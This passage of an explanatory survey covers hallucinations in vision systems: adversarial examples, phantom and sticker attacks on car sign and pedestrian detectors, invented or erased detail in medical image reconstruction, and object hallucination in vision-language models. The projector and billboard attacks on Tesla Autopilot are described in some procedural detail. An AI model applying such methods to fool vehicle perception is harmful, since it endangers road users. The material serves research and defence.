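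Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how real the fragile patterns are. They made versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures, with only fragile patterns or only robust ones. Training a network with labels on the fragile patterns gave 64.5% of the accuracy that training on ordinary pictures gave. For a diffusion model, which learned without labels by removing noise from the pictures, the figure was only 14.1%. With robust patterns, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are more like shortcuts that work for one type of training.

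However, some fragile patterns may be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of features people also use to recognize objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two causes are. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting points and counted an alteration as a bug if it barely changed the copies' answers. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up 64% of successful attacks when each colour value could change by 1 step, 40% at 3 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. They acknowledge that there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds and that the test assumes the copies learn the same patterns from the data.

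After slight cropping, rotation and changes of colour, about 95% of standard adversarial examples kept their false label, while 86% of those designed to fool only one network returned to the correct label. If accidental errors behave the same way, a bug might disappear in the next video frame, but an error based on a pattern in the data could persist, and a backup network trained on the same pictures might repeat it.

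Another theory is that adversarial attacks work because of the way networks store features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that a network can represent more features than it has units by letting them overlap. The overlap normally does little harm, but an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once to activate one that should be off. In small artificial networks, more overlap usually made attacks more effective, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap. In a ResNet-18, they could measure the overlap only indirectly and could not vary it to test its effect. They also note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

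The evidence seems to best support the view that both the data and the network contribute to vulnerability to attack. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which the fragile patterns were largely useless. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, ordinary training on the new set raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% under a weak attack of 3 steps. Under a stronger attack of 8 steps, accuracy reached only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained specifically to resist attacks.

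A network can do well on ordinary test pictures partly by using patterns that people cannot see, and this is the most important finding for understanding accidental errors. In the discussion published by Engstrom and colleagues, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks mention models that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, in pictures that looked plain grey to people. Anything that disturbs this detail, perhaps a different camera or stronger image compression, could cause an error with no visible reason.

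### Projected and displayed phantoms

An attacker can make a car detect a pedestrian who isn't there by showing it a picture of one with a projector or a screen. The picture needs no invisible changes, because it already has the features that the detector responds to. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call such pictures phantoms in *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (Communications of the ACM, 2023).

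On a closed road, researchers projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car's display showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph. In another demonstration, they put a television screen beside the car's route to stand in for a digital billboard and played an advertisement in which a stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. The car, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. In a separate projector test, the car detected every projected sign that stayed visible for more than about 0.4 seconds.

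Both the pedestrian and the stop sign were hallucinations, although the camera recorded the light correctly. The system mistook a picture of each object for the object itself. Labelling the same picture of a pedestrian "person" would be reasonable in a photo album.

Nassi and colleagues attribute these false detections to the detector's training. A detector learns to match outlines, edges and colours, which a phantom shares with the real object. Its training pictures included no projections labelled as false, so it never learned to tell whether an object is real. The same problem of missing lookalikes also arises without an attacker. For example, Faster R-CNN detected people in printed advertisements as pedestrians.

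Training explains only part of the reaction. The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and the projected pedestrian had no depth for them to detect. Nassi and colleagues found that such systems still rely on the camera, because ignoring it could lead to fatal mistakes such as missing a real pedestrian. Engineers have to decide what the car should do when its sensors disagree, and they can't resolve this by adding training pictures. Their decision also affects how often cars brake unnecessarily when nobody is attacking them.

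### A detector for phantoms

Nassi and colleagues built a countermeasure called GhostBusters, which checks each traffic sign that a detector finds. It has four small networks that look at different evidence:

- The surroundings, with the sign itself masked out, to judge whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface, which might show bricks or leaves through a projection.
- The brightness, since a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one.
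- The apparent depth, which it estimates from movement between video frames.

A fifth network combines the results. The whole system has about a million parameters and takes 1.2 milliseconds per sign, so it could plausibly run in a car.

The researchers trained GhostBusters on real signs filmed at night and on phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, it caught 99.4% of the phantoms at a threshold where it rejected no real signs. A single ordinary network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on phantoms rather than from the four-part design, which supports the researchers' view of the cause. Adding GhostBusters reduced the phantoms' average success rate against seven sign detectors from about 90% to less than 1%.

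The method rejected no real signs in the test, but its true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,700, even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs. A car that wrongly rejects a stop sign may drive through it. The test also covered only signs at night, so it does not show how well the method would work on projected pedestrians or in daylight.

### From the laboratory to cars on sale

Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) had released a first version of their research on phantoms by January 2020, so the cars in it are old. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, covers tests of four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The team used stickers that other researchers had designed to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from detectors. Because carmakers keep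 their software secret, the team optimised the stickers on publicly available detectors and then drove the cars past the signs.

Of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which mostly tested how well the stickers worked on other academic detectors.

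One likely reason is that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still responded to it as they drove past the spot. A sticker must therefore hide the sign every time the car might detect it. If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and the sticker works half the time, the probability that it hides the sign all ten times is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%.

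The same memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign. If the sign fools the detector half the time, it has a 99.9% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. An accidental false detection could persist in the same way, unless the car requires several detections before it remembers a sign. Wang and colleagues analysed false-sign attacks mathematically but did not test them on the cars, so the 6.7% applies only to misses and is not evidence that hallucinations are rare.

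The conditions may also have made it harder to hide a sign. The cars drove at only 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 25 mph it would take less than 5 seconds and have fewer chances to detect the sign.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence against small changes is adversarial training. For each training picture, the program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the changed picture its original label. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks that Crawford and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10.

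| Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 87.8 |
| 3 steps | 3.7 | 83.2 |
| 8 steps | 0.7 | 61.6 |
| 16 steps | 0.7 | 14.2 |

The protection is strong against small changes but weakens quickly as they grow. The share of ordinary pictures the network gets wrong also about doubles, from 5.9% to 12.2%. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some loss of accuracy is to be expected, because the network stops using fragile patterns that helped it classify ordinary pictures. Training also takes much more computation, because the program has to search for a harmful change to every picture.

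Training a network to resist attacks does not always help it handle natural changes in images. Gilmer and Hendrycks report that adversarial training made a network more resistant to disturbances in fine detail but lowered its accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. That loss could outweigh the benefit for a car that has to drive in fog.

Adversarial training also doesn't stop confident errors on unfamiliar objects. It teaches the network to give the same answer for any picture within a small distance of a training picture, but a camel differs from every picture of a car, van or truck by far more than 8 steps per colour value. The method also needs a correct label for each picture, and the detector's list has none for a camel. The noise training of Hein and colleagues came closer to preventing these errors, but it did little for unfamiliar things that resembled the training pictures.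 Filtering out-of-distribution inputs, or training on lookalikes labelled as background, addresses the problem more directly. Projecting a pedestrian onto an empty road also makes a large change to the picture, so a detector that resists invisible alterations can still report a pedestrian there.

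## Image reconstruction that invents detail

Some vision systems output a picture instead of labels or boxes. They enlarge small photographs, remove noise from dark ones, or build a medical scan from a scanner's raw readings. A false detail in such a picture usually has no confidence score, so a viewer can easily mistake it for something the instrument recorded.

### What the instrument leaves out

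Engineers describe all of these tasks with one equation:

y = Hx + n

Here x is the true scene as a list of pixel values, H is what the instrument does to it, n is noise, and y is the list of recorded measurements. The program has y and usually a good description of H, and recovering x from them is an inverse problem.

For enlargement, H averages each block of pixels into a single pixel. For simple denoising, H leaves the pixels unchanged, and the only degradation is the noise n. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, meaning how strongly the image contains stripes of each width and direction. To shorten a scan, hospitals can record some of the frequencies and use software to fill in the rest.

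Suppose a scene has two pixels and the instrument records only their sum. If a noiseless reading is 10, the scene could be (5, 5), (9, 1) or any other pair that adds up to 10. Adding any amount t to the first pixel and subtracting it from the second leaves the reading unchanged. These changes, (t, −t), make up the null space of H, the operator that maps the scene to the reading.

The reading favours neither (5, 5) nor (9, 1), so a program needs a prior to choose between them. A prior is an expectation about what scenes usually look like. In older methods, engineers write the prior by hand. A preference for smooth areas, for example, favours (5, 5). A neural network learns its prior from training pictures, so it returns (9, 1) if most of them have a bright left pixel.

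Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the instrument also records one hundredth of the difference between the pixels, which is 0 for (5, 5) and 0.08 for (9, 1). An exact reading would distinguish the two pairs, but a reading with noise typically around 0.1 would not. In practice, the null space also includes changes that the instrument records too weakly to separate from noise.

### Which errors come from the prior

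*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits a reconstruction's error into a part that contradicts the measurements and a part that cannot be checked against them. Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two pixels, the true scene is (5, 5), and the program returns (8, 4). The error is (3, −1), which is the sum of (1, 1) and (2, −2). The (1, 1) part contradicts the measurement because it raises the sum from 10 to 12. The (2, −2) part does not change the sum, so it cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the measurement.

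Bhadra and colleagues display each part as an image, which they call a hallucination map. Anyone can compute the map of contradictions by comparing the output with a simple reconstruction that uses no prior. The null-space map requires the true scene, so researchers can compute it in a simulation but not for a hospital patient.

They tried the method on a simulated MRI scanner that recorded a third of the usual data, with added noise. They trained a U-Net, a common network for image-to-image tasks, on 2,500 images of adult brains, then tested it on 69 more adult images and 69 from a study of children who had had epilepsy surgery. For comparison, they used two methods that need no training images. One uses a hand-written rule that favors smooth areas with sharp edges, and the other fits an untrained network to each scan.

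The table gives the median similarity to the true image in the areas where the null-space map showed the largest coherent errors. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Adult brains | Children's brains |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Hand-written smoothness prior | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Untrained network | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net clearly outperformed the other two methods on adult brains, where its prior was right, but its average score on children's brains was about level with theirs. The average alone makes this change look harmless. However, in one child's image the U-Net produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not. Kelkar told Imaging Technology News (2022) that a hallucination could be anything from a slight flaw at the edge of a tissue to an entire extra fold of brain.

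The children's pictures also came from different scanners, so the experiment does not show whether age, surgery or equipment caused the drop. Bhadra and colleagues warn that their simulated scanner was not meant to be realistic.

Their use of "hallucination" also differs from the usual sense of content that the scene does not contain. They include any null-space error that comes from the prior, such as the loss of fine structures that the two untrained methods smoothed away. They exclude a false structure that appeared in all three reconstructions of one brain because a simulated fault in the measurements caused it, even though it would still mislead a radiologist.

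### Accuracy and stability

A reconstruction method is stable if small changes in the measurements cause only small changes in the picture. In *The troublesome kernel* (2020), Gottschling, Antun and colleagues proved that when there are fewer measurements than pixels, a method can be too accurate to be stable. If a method accurately recovers two different images whose difference lies in or near the null space (the "kernel" of the title), it must be unstable.

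The two-pixel instrument with the weak second reading shows why. Its readings for (5, 5) and (9, 1) differ by only 0.08, while the images are 5.7 apart in straight-line distance. A program that gets both right must therefore magnify a change in the readings about 71 times, so noise of 0.08 is enough to make it reconstruct an evenly lit scene as one with a bright left side. Noise would hardly affect a program that returns (7, 3) in both cases, but that program would be off by 2.8 for both scenes. Without the weak second reading, no program could get both scenes right.

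Some gains in accuracy don't reduce stability. For example, a better prior or better handling of noise can improve an image without adding detail that the measurements don't support. Accuracy starts to trade off against stability when a method separates images that produce nearly the same measurements. In some of the cases that Gottschling and colleagues analysed, deep learning had lower errors than older methods but was unstable, and its instability grew with its advantage in accuracy.

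They also show that the problem does not depend on a particular network design, and that random noise can trigger it with a probability above zero. That probability could still be tiny, so their demonstration matters. They tried 100 random noise patterns on the input of an MRI network and picked the worst result, which had a false dark area. A single new random pattern also produced a false dark area. This test covered only one network and one image, but it suggests that the failure can occur without an attacker.

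The same kind of method can also erase detail. Gottschling and colleagues tested another network, which had been trained to reconstruct pictures of ellipses from simulated X-ray measurements. When they added a detail of a kind that was missing from its training pictures, the network erased it completely. It also distorted the ellipse directly above it, even though it had trained on ellipses.

Making a method very stable doesn't solve the problem either. A program that returns (9, 1) for every reading near 10 is perfectly stable, but it adds a false bright pixel whenever the scene is (5, 5). In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that a method will wrongly carry small details from one image into another if it is too stable, or if it fits the measurements and returns nearly the same picture every time.

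"Small" here is relative to how much the realistic images that fit a given measurement differ from one another. The largest such difference is also an upper limit on the size of any false detail added by a method that returns only realistic images that fit the measurements. If (5, 5) and (9, 1) are the only realistic scenes, the limit is 5.7. Iagaru and colleagues give algorithms for estimating these quantities without knowing the true image, and they tested them on MRI scans, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. But someone has to specify which images are realistic, often by supplying a finite collection of examples, and the guarantee could fail to cover a tumour unlike anything in the collection.

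### The pixelated photograph of Barack Obama

*PULSE* (2020) describes a program that enlarges a picture of a face from as few as 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024. The program uses StyleGAN, a network that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces, and searches for a list that produces a face matching the small picture when shrunk to the same size. This is "face hallucination" in the older, positive sense. The program's developers said that it produces imaginary people and cannot identify anyone.

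In June 2020, someone gave the image-upscaling program PULSE a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned the face of a white man. The result spread quickly and started a public argument about its cause.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the data. StyleGAN had learned from photographs that mostly showed white people, and he said the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, objected that the harms of machine learning cannot be reduced to biased datasets. LeCun replied that he had not meant to suggest they could, and listed the model's design, training objective and deployment as other sources of bias.

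The developers of *PULSE* thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, though other factors might contribute. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with neural networks, put more of the blame on *PULSE*'s search method. He reported that his own search of StyleGAN had produced non-white faces from the same pixelated picture.

Separating the effects of the training data and the search would require changing each while holding the other fixed. LeCun's Senegal example changes the data, but only as a thought experiment. Its outcome is very plausible, since a generator trained only on African faces can hardly produce white ones. Klingemann's trial informally tested a change to the search. If the result holds up, StyleGAN could make suitable faces that *PULSE* did not find, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

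A reconstruction method can also exaggerate an imbalance in the data. Suppose 70% of the realistic faces that fit a small picture are white. A program that always returns the most probable kind of face would return a white one 100% of the time. *PULSE* starts its search from a random point, so it doesn't always return the most probable kind, but it also shows the user one sharp face with no sign of the alternatives.

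Balanced training data would probably have changed the apparent race of the face reconstructed from Obama's picture, which matters, but the face would almost certainly still have been a stranger's. Each pixel in the small picture corresponds to 4,096 pixels in the enlarged one, so a huge number of faces fit the small picture equally well.

### Invented and erased lesions

The same problem is more serious in hospitals, where a false detail can look like disease. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, collected examples from scans that track a radioactive tracer in the body. A denoising program added false lesions to a PET scan. Another program, which generated a PET scan from an MRI scan, overstated glucose uptake in part of the brain, an error that could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.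 Generating PET scans from MRI scans is especially risky because tissue can function abnormally before its structure changes, in which case the MRI scan may not show the abnormality.

Xia and colleagues use "hallucination" only for realistic false additions and call an erased lesion an "illusion". *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) counts both invented and disappearing lesions as hallucinations, so rates from different medical papers may not be comparable. An erased lesion is closer to a detector's miss, though its consequences can be just as bad as those of an invented one.

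Iagaru and colleagues cite a brain MRI study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product, that found new artifacts in 84.8% of the accelerated scan sequences. The study rated image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of cases. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other sequences from the same examinations showed no lesions there. Most artifacts don't look like disease, so the 84.8% is not a rate of false lesions. The accelerated scans also recorded less data than the standard ones, so the figure reflects both faster scanning and the software.

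Researchers test whether such changes affect diagnoses by having radiologists read two versions of the same scans. Kim, Hwang and colleagues did this in *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* (2026), using CT scans from 100 emergency patients with a suspected stroke. Later MRI scans confirmed a stroke in 50 of them and found none in the rest. Two trainee radiologists and two experienced neuroradiologists scored both versions of each scan, one processed conventionally and the other with a deep-learning denoiser. The table shows how many patients each reader rated as more than 75% likely to have had a stroke.

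| Reader | 50 with a stroke: conventional | 50 with a stroke: deep learning | 50 without: conventional | 50 without: deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee 1 | 25 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Trainee 2 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuroradiologist 1 | 34 | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Neuroradiologist 2 | 26 | 35 | 3 | 11 |

All four readers in a study by Kim and colleagues preferred the denoised images, but only the two trainees became better at distinguishing patients with stroke from those without. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader scores a random patient with stroke above a random patient without stroke, rose from 0.844 to 0.888 for the trainees and fell from 0.911 to 0.857 for the two neuroradiologists. With only two readers in each group, and no significant change for any single reader, the difference between the groups may not hold elsewhere.

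The false alarms in this study were probably misreadings of real detail rather than hallucinations. In the case of one 79-year-old woman, all four readers saw nothing on the conventional image but suspected a stroke on the denoised one. Kim and colleagues think that the software made old damage stand out and that the readers mistook it for new damage.

Other reader studies have had better results. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers looked for 117 brain tumours in scans of 47 patients. Their average detection score was 0.797 with a reconstruction that only removes noise and 0.842 with one that also sharpens the image. All three marked fewer false tumours on the sharpened images, although the drop was significant for only one reader. They did not find significantly more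 real tumours. Both reconstructions used deep learning, so the study doesn't show how either compares with conventional processing.

*Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (2025) reports a similar gain for tiny bleeds in the brain, from an average of 0.645 to 0.690 across three readers. But while two readers marked slightly fewer false bleeds on the sharpened images, the third marked 39 instead of 20.

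Better-looking images don't always improve detection. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography* (2025), three readers rated the deep-learning images of leg veins as better overall, but their detection of blood clots did not change significantly. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that at very low radiation doses, small, faint lesions can become harder to see even though standard noise measures improve.

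These studies suggest that learned reconstruction often helps and sometimes misleads, depending on the reader and the task. They reveal little about how often it invents a lesion, because reader studies count readers' mistakes, which can have other causes, and 47 or 100 patients are too few to measure a rare fault.

### Consistency with the measurements

The most obvious remedy is to adjust the picture to agree with the measurements. Suppose the program returns (8, 4) for two pixels whose measured sum is 10. Subtracting 1 from each pixel gives (7, 3), which matches the measurement. This correction doesn't require knowing the true scene, but Bhadra and colleagues point out that it only fixes the part of the error that is detectable from the measurements. If the scene was (5, 5), each corrected pixel is still off by 2.

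The invented (9, 1) passes the same consistency check perfectly. So does the white man's face, because *PULSE* searches for faces that match the small photograph. The check is still useful because it rules out pictures that contradict the instrument's measurements. When the data are noisy, the match should be only approximate, because an exact match would copy the noise into the picture.

### Several possible images

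A program can also generate and show several pictures that fit the measurements. Ten different faces from one pixelated photograph would have made it obvious that the program could not identify the person. Doctors have little time to compare ten versions of a medical scan, so software can combine them into an uncertainty map that highlights the pixels that vary most. If half the versions have pixel values (5, 5) and half have (9, 1), each pixel differs from its average by 2, and the map marks both as doubtful.

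But the samples come from the same learned prior that produced the error. Suppose the training data lead a program to produce (9, 1) 95% of the time, although the two scenes are equally common at the hospital using it. The chance that all ten samples show (9, 1), leaving the uncertainty map blank, is then 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps can be miscalibrated in this way and present a hallucination as a high-confidence feature.

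### Comparing versions and measuring more

Kim and colleagues recommend that experienced radiologists look at the conventional image alongside the denoised one. The comparison can reveal what the software changed, but it can't supply information the scanner never recorded, because both images come from the same raw data. Xia and colleagues add that without a reference image, even experienced readers may be misled.

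Only another measurement can shrink the null space. If a second instrument accurately records the difference between the two pixels, a sum of 10 and a difference of 0 leave (5, 5) as the only answer. In the Deep Resolve Boost study, additional MRI sequences provided the extra measurements and showed that the suspicious marks were false. Extra measurements require a longer scan or, for CT and PET, more radiation, and learned reconstruction is supposed to reduce both. Xia and colleagues suggest using measured hallucination rates to set a minimum dose below which hospitals should not rely on the software, but nuclear medicine doesn't yet have the benchmark of labelled hallucinations needed to calculate that dose.

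## Why vision-language models describe absent objects

A vision-language model may describe an object that isn't in an image because its training captions often mention that object alongside ones that are. For example, it may add a fork when captioning a photograph that shows only a plate and a cup on a table, because captions that mention plates often mention forks too. Reconstruction programs make a similar mistake when they fill gaps in their measurements with details that were common in their training pictures.

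### From an image to a sentence

A typical vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then takes the converted patches and the user's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

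Engineers usually build vision-language models from existing parts. The encoder often comes from CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with text, and the language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text. The connector between them varies more. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes some connectors that pass the image patches through a small layer and others that condense them into a fixed number of summaries.

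To choose the next token, the language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the image, the question and the answer so far. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the answer so far is "The table has a plate and a", and the scores are 2.2 for "fork" and 2.0 for "cup". If these were the only options, "fork" would have a probability of 55%.

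Without the image, the same text might give "fork" a score of 2.6 and "cup" 0.8, which makes the probability of "fork" 86%. These scores reflect the language prior, the model's predictions from the text alone. In this example the image moves the probabilities towards the right answer, but not far enough.

Models commonly pick a token from the probabilities in one of two ways, and the difference matters a lot when judging remedies for hallucination. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "fork". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "cup" 45% of the time.

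### One false word leads to another

Once a model has wrongly written "fork" in a caption, it uses that word to help predict the next token. "A plate, a fork and a" makes "knife" more likely, and nothing in the text marks "fork" as a mistake.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, measured how strongly a few words can affect the text a model generates next. They gave a model a picture with a small, distant car and changed the opening phrase of the prompt from "In this picture," to "On the road,". The score for "car" rose sharply. The same change also raised the score when they used a blank image, so the increase did not depend on a car being in the picture.

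The image also seems to influence the model less as the answer gets longer. In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's probabilities with and without the image at each position in its answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The divergence averaged 1.36 at the first token and 0.42 at the thirteenth, but it rose and fell in between. Ren and colleagues take this to mean that later tokens carry a greater risk of hallucination.

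But part of that decline would happen even in a perfectly accurate model, because the run without the image still included the words the model had already written while using the image. By the thirteenth token, the text may already describe much of the image, so removing the image changes less.

### Counting absent objects in captions

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those that people have labelled in the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives its two scores as

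CHAIR-I = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR-S = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

Suppose one caption mentions a table, a chair, a cup, a fork and a knife, but the fork and knife are not in the picture. A second caption mentions a dog, a ball and a bench, all of them present. Two of the eight objects mentioned are absent, so CHAIR-I is 25%. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIR-S is 50%.

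CHAIR-S depends heavily on caption length. If each mentioned object has an independent 5% chance of being absent, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 40% chance. A model can therefore improve its score by writing less. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) reports a third metric, F1, for this reason. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, so leaving objects out lowers it.

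The labels also limit what CHAIR can measure. They usually come from COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, and cover only 80 kinds of object. Candles are not among them, so CHAIR does not count an invented candle as an error. Annotators overlooked many objects in COCO, and CHAIR can mark a caption wrong for correctly mentioning one of them. Researchers often calculate CHAIR for captions written by people to estimate how much of the score comes from missing labels.

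### Asking yes-or-no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids the problem of caption length by asking questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present. *ESC* (2026) describes three versions, each with six questions about each of 500 COCO images, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

- The random version picks any object that is not in the image.
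- The popular version picks objects that are common in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version picks objects that often appear with the ones in the image, such as a fork when there is a plate.

Accuracy on POPE counts hallucinations (wrong "yes" answers) and misses (wrong "no" answers) equally. In *SDCD*, Xia, Wang and Li (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL, an open model released in 2025, which answered 81.7% of the random version correctly. It missed 532 of the 1,500 present objects (64.5% recall) and falsely reported only 16 of the 1,500 absent ones (98.4% precision). On the adversarial version it falsely reported 42. More than 90% of the errors on both versions were misses, so accuracy is a very poor measure of how often the model hallucinated.

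The same model hallucinates much more often when it writes free-form descriptions. Bendre and colleagues had three models describe 500 COCO images in detail with greedy decoding. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Released | Captions with an absent object (CHAIR-S) | Mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIR-I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 2023 | 50.0 | 13.9 |
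| InternVL3, 8 billion | 2025 | 29.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 2025 | 22.8 | 7.3 |

A model has many more chances to go wrong when writing a caption than when answering a single question, and each error can lead to another. The two newer models are much better than LLaVA-1.5, but still describe something absent in roughly a quarter of their captions.

These models are small, and the largest models of 2026 may well do better. But each of the ten large models that Guo, Qian and colleagues tested on edited photographs failed to detect a missing part in at least a quarter of cases.

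### Does the encoder or the language model cause the error?

If the encoder's numbers wrongly indicate a fork, the language model has little chance of getting the caption right. If the numbers are accurate but the language prior outweighs them, the error comes from the language model. Researchers disagree about which error is more common, and most of their evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, which combines a CLIP encoder with the language model Vicuna.

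Ren and colleagues attribute these errors to the language model. They collected POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its image encoder, CLIP, alone on the same pictures. CLIP can encode text as well as images, so they judged whether an object was present by measuring how closely the picture matched the phrase "A photo of a [object]". This method was right 83% of the time, and they concluded that the encoder can detect objects even where the full model fails.

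The 83% is much weaker evidence than it looks. The precision and recall in Ren and colleagues' results (83.7% and 98.3%) imply that the object was present in about 82% of these questions, so a program that always answered "present" would have scored about the same. Most of the cases were misses, where the object was present. In the real hallucinations, where it was absent, the encoder test rejected it only about 15% of the time.

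The experiment shows that the encoder often registers objects that LLaVA-1.5 fails to report. It does not show that the encoder correctly rejects absent objects, which is what matters for hallucinations. It also does not show that the encoder is at fault, because requiring a closer match would have rejected more absent objects.

Their second experiment compared the model's probabilities with and without the image. The average divergence was 0.46 when LLaVA-1.5 was wrong and 1.20 when it was right, so the image changed the probabilities less when the model was wrong. A strong language prior would produce this result, but so would a weak signal from the encoder, because an image that provides little information can't move the answer far from the prior. Ma and colleagues found that the score for "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area in the picture, which suggests that small objects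 give a weak signal.

Xia and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the encoder. They argue that it recognises patches of local texture regardless of whether they form an object, so a pillow with a texture like cat fur leads the model to report a cat. To test this, they cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, which keeps most of the texture but destroys the overall shape. They then asked about present and absent objects in 1,000 images. Shuffling sharply lowered the score for "yes" when the object was present, but raised it when the object was absent, on average above the score for "no".

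Destroying an image can also make a model say "yes" less often. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) added noise to images instead of shuffling them, and LLaVA-1.5's rate of "yes" answers fell from 39% to 28%. The texture that survives shuffling may therefore be what suggests the absent object. However, the two studies used different questions, and shuffled pictures are so unlike ordinary photographs that the model's answers about them may not explain its errors on ordinary photographs.

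Xia and colleagues also point out that CLIP and a similar encoder still recognise many shuffled pictures. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because in the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, people recognised shuffled pictures about as well as CLIP did.

Better evidence that the language model contributes to these errors comes from its internal layers. Bendre and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the object in the question was present from the numbers LLaVA-1.5 computes at each layer. The probe did well from the eighth layer onwards, although the model still answered "yes" about some absent objects. This suggests that information about the object often reaches the language model but has too little effect on the answer.

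Part of the probe's success may come from the wording of the questions, because some objects are more often absent in POPE than others. It still separated present from absent objects fairly well when the researchers covered the image in noise. (A random present object ranked above a random absent one 78% of the time.)

These experiments don't show that any one part of a model causes the errors by itself. They also can't show what causes errors in current models, whose encoders and language models have both changed since 2023. Experiments that keep the image the same and change only the question provide stronger evidence for the influence of text.

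### When the question overrides the image

The question "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" presupposes that there is a cap. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used questions like this in HalluScope, a test described in *When Prompts Override Vision*. For each image, they asked whether each of three objects was there: one that was present, an unrelated one that was absent, and an absent one that usually appears in such scenes. They then asked a question that presupposed the third object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one set of 3,000 images. For the last column, a correct answer had to reject the false assumption.

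| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Typical absent object | Typical absent object, taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

The difference between the last two columns is the clearest evidence that text can override an image. Both columns concern the same absent object in the same image, so the encoder's output should be about the same. Yet InternVL3.5 answered correctly 65% of the time when asked whether the object was there, and only 42% of the time when the question assumed it was.

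Khayatan and colleagues also attribute the lower scores on typical absent objects to the language model's knowledge of which objects appear together. This is harder to establish, because ordinary detectors with no language model also report absent objects that fit the surroundings. Some of the absent objects may also resemble something in the picture. In the baseball scene, the detection program used to list the objects reported a cap, which a later check removed.

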